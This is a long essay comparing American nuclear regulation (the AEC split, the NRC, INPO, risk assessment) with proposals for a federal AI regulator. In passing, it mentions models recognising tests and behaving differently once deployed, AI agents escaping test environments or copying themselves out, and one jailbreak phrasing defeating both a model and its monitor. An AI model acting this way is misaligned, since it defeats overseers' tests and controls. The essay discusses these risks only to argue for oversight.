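The NRC (2014) credits the United States with leading the way to credible oversight by separating the regulator from the promoter. A later NRC timeline attributes the break-up to widespread criticism of the dual mandate as a conflict of interest. That criticism was an important cause, but the order of events suggests that energy policy determined when the break-up happened.

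President Nixon proposed the split in June 1973, as part of a plan to bring federal energy research into one agency. Most of the researchers and laboratories it needed belonged to the AEC. His plan was to move them to the new agency, ERDA, and leave the regulators in a renamed commission. In October, Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States. A bill to carry out the plan reached the House on 15 November and passed five weeks later by 355 votes to 25. The final version passed the House in October 1974 by 372 votes to 1. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a memorandum for President Ford, the bill's sponsor was Holifield, known in Congress as "Mr. Atomic Energy".

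He was an unlikely sponsor for a law that punished the AEC. But ERDA promised more money for energy research, including the breeder, and an agency responsible for coal and solar power as well as reactors could hardly keep licensing reactors. Supporters of nuclear power could also hope that the public would trust an independent regulator more. Wellock and Boyle, the historians of the NRC and DOE, wrote the first detailed account of the Act's passage. Boyle told the Department of Energy (2025) that various factors led to the AEC's abolition, and he ties the debates of 1974 to the search for a safe and secure energy supply. Safety critics had asked for separation for years and had made it respectable by 1973, but Congress acted only after the oil embargo, and within a year of it.

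The Act declared that separating regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. It gave the NRC five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and an office to do its own safety research. Companies that built or supplied reactors had to report serious defects to the NRC, which had to publish regular reports on abnormal events. The Act ended the dual mandate for private companies, but the NRC had no power to regulate the safety of the weapons plants, so the government continued to judge the safety of most of its own nuclear sites.

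The Joint Committee lasted less than three years after the break-up. Critics thought it was too close to the industry, and other committees wanted its jurisdiction. In January 1977 the House gave its legislative powers to several standing committees, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee later that year.

### American bodies that both promote and assess AI

No American agency licenses AI as the AEC licensed reactors, but several both promote AI and assess its risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow. The Biden administration created the center as the AI Safety Institute. When Commerce renamed it in June 2025, it also told the center to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

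Commerce has a similar conflict over advanced chips, since it approves their export and also investigates smuggling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then. Commerce agents also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. An agency with no stake in chip sales could more easily answer the suspicion that it had gone easy on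 Nvidia, though these events don't prove that Commerce did.

DOE runs the Genesis Mission, and the two Senate bills already described would also have it test frontier models. The White House runs a voluntary program to test new models' cyber capabilities, while the president talks about buying shares in the companies that develop them. In November 2026 he personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned.

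None of these testing programmes can refuse a licence, so officials can't repeat the AEC's mistake of approving plants before anyone has tested their safety systems. They could more easily repeat its handling of the core-cooling tests by delaying a study, denying it funds or withholding a result that reflects badly on a favoured programme.

### What separation can fix

Moving the AI centre out of Commerce would remove one source of pressure on it, but an independent agency would still depend on Congress for money, on the president for its leaders and on developers for access to their models. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that even the NRC has never been fully independent of the rest of government. According to Geiger's *The transformation of the NRC* (2026), the agency's mandate and its relationship with the executive branch changed more in 2025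 than in any comparable period in the previous four decades. Similarly, Price's staff at the AEC gained some distance from the promotional divisions in 1961, but the Joint Committee kept demanding faster licences.

So separating promotion from regulation partly moves capture elsewhere, but it is still useful because it makes the conflict between them easier to see. Shaw could settle a dispute between safety and the breeder reactor by moving money from one line of his budget to another, and few people outside the AEC would notice. Two agencies with separate budgets would have to argue the dispute before the White House or Congress, where other people could take sides.

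The main argument against separation was that a regulator needs the knowledge gained from doing the research. AEC and industry officials told the Joint Committee in 1967 that nuclear technology was still too new for separation. The AEC's general counsel added in 1968 that a separate agency would duplicate administrative work and make informal consultation harder, though he admitted that it would judge safety more objectively. Representative John Anderson, a member of the Joint Committee, replied that researchers could pass new information to an independent regulator without much difficulty.

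The core-cooling affair supports both sides. Manufacturers thought much of the AEC's safety research unnecessary, and without a public research programme the errors in the computer models might never have been found. But belonging to the same agency did not keep the regulators informed. Price's staff complained that they could not get the costs and schedules of experiments they needed, and Hanauer found out about the dismantled equipment by asking. The regulators needed control of some of the research money, which the 1974 Act gave the NRC, but not a duty to promote reactors.

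An AI regulator would have more trouble obtaining this knowledge, because it would inherit nothing like the AEC's laboratories. It would need its own computing power, salaries high enough to hire experts away from the developers, and a legal right to test models before release. Without these it would depend on the developers' own results, and independence from the Commerce Department would not help much.

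### A joint committee for AI

In November 2026, after Democrats won majorities in both houses, some of them proposed a new congressional committee on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to support a select committee, a special committee for one subject. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, he wanted strong requirements for outside evaluation of AI, measures against national security threats and clear rules to hold companies accountable. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, preferred a joint committee of both houses because AI affects so many areas. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also supports a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026). The center is mainly worried about AI systems that automate AI research, a danger it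 considers urgent.

Existing committees could lose jurisdiction over AI to a new one. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House and Senate chairs were lobbying against one. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee.

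| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Proposed AI committee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Permanent, created by the 1946 Act | Undecided |
| Power over bills | All bills on atomic energy | Undecided, and existing chairs object |
| Main source of information | One agency, with a legal duty to report everything | Many agencies and private companies |
| Subject | One new technology, mostly government property | A technology used across the economy |

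The Joint Committee was easier to create because atomic energy was new in 1946 and no established committee had much claim to it. AI already affects trade, defence, employment, health care and taxation, so a committee with power over every AI bill would take work from most of the others. The AEC owned or licensed nearly all American nuclear technology, so it could tell the Joint Committee nearly everything about it. No agency knows that much about AI, so a new committee would need the power to compel testimony and documents from companies.

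The chairs are protecting their own power, but they have a better argument than they have made so far. For thirty years a single committee held all of Congress's expertise on nuclear power, and when it grew too close to the industry, critics had no other committee to turn to. A select committee could have expert staff and subpoena power while the standing committees kept control of legislation. If it also expired after one or two Congresses, its members would have less time to become champions of the industry they oversaw, as Holifield did.

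## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and industry peer review since 1975

The NRC started work in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished licensing cases. It also inherited the undefined legal standard of "adequate protection". Researchers who take the NRC as a model for AI safety licences have to answer critics who blame it for the scarcity of new American reactors since the 1970s.

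### How the NRC judges safety

In 1956 the AEC told Congress that public safety depended on recognising possible accidents, making them improbable, and using containment buildings and remote sites to protect people if one happened. Engineers could not yet calculate how probable an accident was. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that they instead made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and designed plants to survive them.

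They also relied on defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between the hazard and the public so that no single failure causes a disaster. In an ordinary reactor, ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes hold the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a thick concrete building surrounds the vessel. Evacuation plans come last. A later barrier may work even if an earlier one fails for a reason nobody foresaw.

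Since 1978 the NRC has also stationed its own inspectors at power plants, and each site now has at least two. These resident inspectors can go anywhere in the plant, watch the control room and read the maintenance records. The NRC pays them and has normally moved them within seven years, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

The NRC estimates how often accidents will happen mainly through probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the failure rates of a plant's parts. A study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the method. The AEC commissioned the study, and the NRC published it in 1975 as WASH-1400. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes three levels of analysis: damage to the core, release of radiation from the containment building, and harm to people and the environment.

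The first level uses event trees. The *Event tree* entry in the NRC's glossary defines one as a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks in a reactor once every 500 years on average. The main emergency pumps fail to start one time in 100, and when that happens, the operators fail to start a backup system one time in 20. If the main pumps do start, they eventually empty their tank and must switch to water collected from the floor, and this switch fails one time in 1,000.

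| Main pumps | Next step | Outcome | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Switch to floor water works | Safe | Once in 506 years |
| Work | Switch to floor water fails | Core damage | Once in 505,000 years |
| Fail | Backup works | Safe | Once in 53,000 years |
| Fail | Backup fails | Core damage | Once in 1,000,000 years |

Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives its frequency. For the last row, 1/500 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000 a year. The two rows that end in core damage add up to about three in a million a year, or once in 336,000 years. Analysts repeat this for fires, power cuts and other starting events, and add the results to get the plant's core damage frequency.

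A second diagram, a fault tree, shows how to calculate a figure such as the one in 100. Suppose there are two main pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 20. Both would fail by coincidence one time in 400. But if they share a power supply that fails three times in 400, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 100, and three quarters of that risk comes from the power supply. A third pump on the same supply would remove less than a quarter of the risk.

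Risk estimates are limited by the quality of the data and by the analyst's ability to foresee how accidents could happen. Guerra and Khlaaf note that WASH-1400 used uncertain figures for equipment reliability and overlooked some causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing parts. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had made the risks sound trivial.

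### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. Because of a misleading reading from another instrument, they also thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, roughly 1 per cent of a year's natural exposure.

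In the event tree above, this accident would start on the safe branch because the pumps worked, but the tree has no branch for operators who turn off working pumps. Yet WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error were a greater danger than the large pipe breaks the AEC had focused on. The accident revived interest in WASH-1400's method. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) traces the accident's influence to the NRC's formal 1995 policy on risk assessment.

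In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wanted to warn other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report of October 1979 concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. It put only part of the blame on the operators, who had poor training, confusing instruments and no knowledge of the incident in Ohio. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on hardware and assuming that a plant that followed its rules was safe. It recommended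 replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, which did not happen, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards.

The NRC then demanded better training, clearer control rooms and workable evacuation plans. It put resident inspectors at every site and created an office to study incidents across the industry. Kemeny's commission had also wanted the NRC to explain how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had suggested numerical safety goals seven weeks after the accident.

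The commissioners adopted such goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the added risk of prompt death should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents, and the added risk of fatal cancer no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk from other causes. In 1990 they accepted a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 a year for each reactor as a useful benchmark. If all 94 American reactors only just met that benchmark, the country could expect about one damaged core a century.

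According to the NRC history, the commissioners decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large for these numbers to serve as licensing requirements. NRC staff could use them to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough, but not to pass or fail a particular plant.

### Inspection by other utilities

The nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

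The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives a plant's rating to its owner but not to the public. The owners' chief executives meet every year and learn how their colleagues' plants did, which embarrasses the owners of bad ones. The industry's mutual insurer also requires members to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep secret the INPO reports it had received.

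Peer pressure was not always enough. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, describes how INPO spent years criticising the way the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was run, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC, which unlike INPO had the power to close a plant, ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

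Both the NRC and the industry's peer reviewers missed a worse problem at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers found that acid from the cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Only a lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurised water. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that might have found the damage sooner. Its inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC had no legal duty to promote nuclear power, but it was still reluctant to impose the cost of a shutdown.

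### An INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He discloses that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board but is not an employee. He argues that regulation involves both learning about new risks and imposing binding rules, and that INPO succeeded because it stuck to learning. He wants a few large American developers to start a consortium to review each member's work, and then to expand it.

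Victor sees an advantage in AI's concentration, since a handful of companies control most of the frontier, whereas INPO began with dozens of utilities. He also expects difficulty with staffing, because few AI companies will lend their best engineers or let rivals see their methods. He proposes hiring engineers who care about safety and paying them well enough to stay.

Even if reviewers were available, giving them access to AI developers would be a problem. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a reviewer who visited all of them would learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

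Competition also makes AI companies depend on each other differently than utilities did. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj calls AI companies hostages of one another and offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. He says that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. A badly run reactor threatened the whole nuclear industry's reputation, but it gave other owners no reason to run theirs badly. Peer review can expose a reckless AI developer but can't stop it from winning customers.

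AI companies also have no regulator like the NRC behind them. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government has lost the ability to intervene credibly. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that AI executives at the White House promised internal controls and outside analysts on 29 September. President Trump, however, remains strongly opposed to government regulation. If an AI institute found a case like Peach Bottom, it could write a scathing letter, but no agency has clear authority to order a shutdown.

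A consortium could still be useful for sharing information about incidents, and such sharing might have prevented Three Mile Island. Reviewers could also recognise weak security, missing records or a test environment that an AI agent could escape. They would be less able to judge whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested, because no developer yet knows how to ensure that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed evaluators who work inside AI companies. Victor likes the idea but says the evaluators would need more independence.

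### Safer plants and missing reactors

Nobody is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial power reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists, whose questions had embarrassed the AEC at the core-cooling hearings, counts one case in four decades in which equipment problems led to core damage. Plants also became more reliable, producing about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90 per cent or more since the early 2000s. The NRC was not solely responsible for these improvements. INPO shared good practice, operators gained experience, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from smaller utilities.

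Construction has a much worse record. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they ordered none for about thirty years. The decline therefore started before Three Mile Island, and utilities had placed some of the cancelled orders before the NRC existed.

Weak demand explains much of the collapse in reactor orders in the 1970s. Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year, and utilities ordered plants expecting this to continue. After the oil embargo, electricity use grew less than half as fast, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. They also cancelled coal plants, which the NRC did not regulate.

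High interest rates and long construction times made the remaining plants far more expensive, and their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, spread evenly over construction, and the owner borrows all of it. If construction takes six years at 6 per cent interest, the total is about $1.2 billion. Doubling either the time or the interest rate raises it to between $1.4 and $1.5 billion, but doubling both raises it to $2.1 billion. New safety rules after 1979 forced owners to rebuild parts of unfinished plants just as interest rates reached record levels. Each year of delay cost more when rates were high, so one can't assign a fixed share of the cost to regulation.

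Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why reactor costs rose in a 2020 article in the journal *Joule*. They found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of this. Some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the study does not show that the NRC was blameless, but it does show that cutting safety rules alone would not have made reactors cheap.

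Construction failures were the main problem in recent US reactor projects. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Westinghouse, the designer, had started with incomplete plans, and factory-built sections arrived late or needed repair. The NRC added to the delay by requiring the design to withstand an aircraft crash, which meant changing the outer building, but most of the delay came after licensing.

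The NRC's critics have a stronger case on new designs. NuScale, which develops small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million on its first design and application, and final certification took about six years. But the company's first project was cancelled in 2023, months after certification, because its electricity had become too expensive to attract enough buyers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction* (2026), the head of ClearPath, a conservative energy group, told Congress that mandatory hearings cost developers over $500,000 and delayed projects by six months on average. Congress could reasonably drop hearings that nobody has requested, but this would not have prevented the delays and cost overruns at Vogtle.

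The evidence supports a moderate version of the charge against the NRC. Its rules and delays raised costs, perhaps by a lot in the years after Three Mile Island, but demand had already collapsed, and later projects failed mainly because of bad construction. The critics are also right about its incentives, since people blame a safety regulator for an accident but seldom for a useful plant that was never built. An AI regulator would have the same bias toward caution, with far more useful products at stake.

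### Independence under pressure

Congress tried to correct this bias with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors. The act also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to call for efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Congress changed the regulator's priorities through ordinary legislation, with support from both parties.

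President Trump went much further in 2025. His executive orders put the NRC's rule-making under White House review and gave the agency 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. They also told the NRC to consult the Defense Department and DOE about radiation limits. The AI Now Institute objects that both departments have a stake in AI and no relevant experience with such limits. In June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a reason. The law restricts the president's power to dismiss NRC commissioners, as it did for AEC commissioners, but the Supreme Court has since taken up whether Congress may impose such restrictions.

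Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The White House wants to cut the agency's budget by another 8.1 per cent. An opinion column in Fierce Network points out that this would save taxpayers little, because licence fees already cover more than 80 per cent of the budget.

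The chairman, Ho Nieh, promised senators that faster reviews would involve no "rubber-stamping", and told them the country urgently needed more energy for AI data centres and industry. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* quotes Crowell's warning that the NRC is meeting its deadlines because it is reviewing applications almost one at a time. Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that the agency was changing how it licensed reactors, rather than doing the same work faster with fewer people. This disagreement can't be settled until the NRC has to review several unfamiliar designs at once.

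In 2026 the dispute reached the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had warned the AEC about the Fermi reactor seventy years earlier. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule published on 17 November that would limit the committee to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it would lose the right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

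Supporters say this will let the experts concentrate on what matters. Maria Korsnick, head of the industry's trade association, and Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, both value the committee but want its role narrowed (EIN Presswire, *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*). In November, the House passed a bill to write similar limits into law (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Democrats had objected to it in July (Patteson, 2026, *Democrats sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of new nuclear reactors*).

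The NRC expects the rule to save about $390,000 a year, which is very little for an agency of its size. But the rule discourages the kind of broad advice that the committee gave in 1979 and 1980, which led to the safety goals. The commissioners can still ask for such advice, but they may not know what to ask.

None of this shows that American reactors have become less safe. The 1974 Act separated promotion from regulation, but a president who wants more reactors has found ways to pressure the regulator without reuniting the two. He wants more reactors partly to meet the AI industry's demand for electricity.

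### Risk thresholds for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers prove their systems are safe enough before building or releasing them. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk. The developer would then submit its security and emergency plans, along with evidence about how the model behaves under attack, how it works internally and how the company trained it. The paper's illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

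These limits don't specify a time period. The NRC's benchmark applies to one reactor for one year, so multiplying it by the number of reactors gives the country's total annual risk. If an AI limit applied separately to every model, the total risk would grow with each release.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker than advocates suggest. Wasil and colleagues write that reactor designs must meet the core damage figure, and *Taking control* (2023) describes the 0.1 per cent cancer goal as a test that reactor developers have to pass. The NRC's commissioners rejected using the numbers as requirements in 1990, even though engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to show that a system is safe in this sense.

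A less numerical option is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six British industries use them and explains how AI developers might write one. But somebody has to decide what "safe enough" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, since replaced, for promising to reduce some risks to "acceptable levels" without defining those levels.

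The main technical objection is that AI has no known failure rates to put into an event tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) accepts much of this. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power system's generators, cables and switches, but they cannot divide a neural network into such parts. Its behaviour may also change after further training or in a new setting. The paper therefore asks assessors to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, record their assumptions and place each risk within a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten.

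Even measured failure rates could mislead. Suppose a model wrongly gives help with a weapon in one of every 1,000 attempts, and a separate monitor misses one in 100 of those answers. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But unlike a reactor's pumps, these safeguards face opponents who can keep trying, and someone who makes 100,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the wording that gets past the model also gets past the monitor, the monitor adds nothing, just as a second pump is no help when both pumps lose the same power supply.

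David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches. When he left the company in 2026, he warned that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently once people use them, according to The Straits Times. If they do, test results would understate the real failure rate by an unknown amount.

In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson called on AI developers to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* quotes his view that AI laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than those industries, even though losing control of AI could do more harm than a meltdown. According to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*, he is still working out how to put this into practice.

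Defence in depth seems easier to transfer to AI than numerical limits, because nobody has to know how often each barrier will fail. However, the barriers must fail for different reasons. A developer could combine a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with a monitor built by another team, restricted internet access, and staff who can cut off the computers. Probabilistic risk assessment could help find weaknesses that several of these barriers share. WASH-1400's estimates were unreliable, but it drew attention to small leaks and human error. An AI regulator could require the analysis for that purpose without making approval depend on the final number.

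### Eighteen months and three weeks

Even a fast nuclear review is slow by AI standards. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, well ahead of schedule. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google released Gemini 3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and each company claimed the best results on some important tests. An 18-month review would have delayed Gemini 3's release until May 2027.

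Part of this difference is reasonable. A reactor's first licence lasts forty years, and an 18-month review is less than 4 per cent of that time. For a model with a useful life of one year, the same proportion would be about two weeks. A regulator could run tests in two weeks if it had prepared them in advance, but it could not properly investigate a surprising result. It would need the power to extend the review in such cases, and developers would have a strong commercial reason to fight every extension.

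Resident inspectors are the part of the NRC's system best suited to the pace of AI development. They could watch how a company trains, stores and uses a model before anyone outside the company knows about it, without waiting for an application. A regulator could approve a developer's security and testing procedures once, then have inspectors check that staff followed them for each new model. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do some of this work. To resemble the NRC's inspectors, they would have to be paid by someone other than the developer and report to an agency that could stop a training run or a release.

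## Proposals for a dedicated federal AI regulator, 2023 to 2026

No American agency can order a developer to stop training a frontier model or to hold one back from release. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told the witnesses to explain in plain English what rules they would write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's computers, and audits by independent experts. Christina Montgomery of IBM said Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

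Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made the academic case. It argued that frontier models would be hard to regulate under ordinary law because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, and spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. Developers also do not know how to guarantee that a model will behave safely in use. The paper asked governments to have experts write safety standards, require developers to register and report their work, and give some authority the power to enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the paper acknowledged that companies might capture the regulator.

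Senators proposed several versions of a federal AI regulator. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent body to license advanced models, though their later Risk Evaluation Act would only require testing. In 2024 a group led by Mitt Romney wanted an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. None of these proposals became law. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

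### The case for one agency

Few people outside the AI companies understand frontier models well. An agency that hired fifty of these people would probably judge a model better than ten agencies with five each. The AEC's tiny hazards staff of 1955 would have been worse off if Congress had split it among departments.

A regulator can also act before anyone is harmed. Courts award damages afterwards, which is too late if a developer has already published a model's weights or cannot pay for the harm. But requiring approval in advance offers little protection if the regulator's tests are inadequate. The AEC, for example, approved emergency cooling systems that were untried.

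The remaining argument concerns accountability. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained to the Trump administration that its oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and its standards for judging them were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). New laws could add to the confusion, because separate bills would give powers over frontier models to the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and to the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department. If Congress passed them all, a developer would answer to four departments, and each could blame the others for failing to stop a dangerous model.

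The AEC's record suggests that putting a single agency in charge makes it clear whom to blame but does little to make the agency candid. The AEC was clearly responsible for reactor safety in 1971, but it still kept its engineers' doubts about emergency cooling from the public for as long as it could.

### The designs of 2026

The proposal closest to the NRC comes from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who reviewed federal regulations in the Obama White House. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require regular reports and write rules that weigh costs against benefits. It could also impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license anything. Without licensing power, the commission would lack the NRC's main tool and would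 have to notice a danger before it could act.

The draft with the most powerful sponsors was never published. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, negotiated it with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care", under which developers of the most capable models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the product, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on the same risks. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let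 Washington block unsafe models* (2026) identifies control of the safety tests as the main dispute.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has focused on access to AI models before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes one of his bills, which would require developers to let the NSA examine a frontier model at least 21 days in advance. The White House's existing review scheme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Warner also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. That bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access. Developers usually test a finished model for some weeks anyway, so the requirement could delay a release by less than 45 days. Even a shorter delay could hurt a developer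 whose rivals release new models within weeks of one another.

The FRONTIER Act, which California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in the summer of 2026, has support from both parties. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license the organisations that audit developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The models themselves would not need a licence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

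The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress could sensibly make that judgment, but it is an awkward one for an auditor under a department that exists to promote business. The NRC's "adequate protection" standard is also vague, but it does not allow the agency to accept a weak cooling system because the reactor is profitable.

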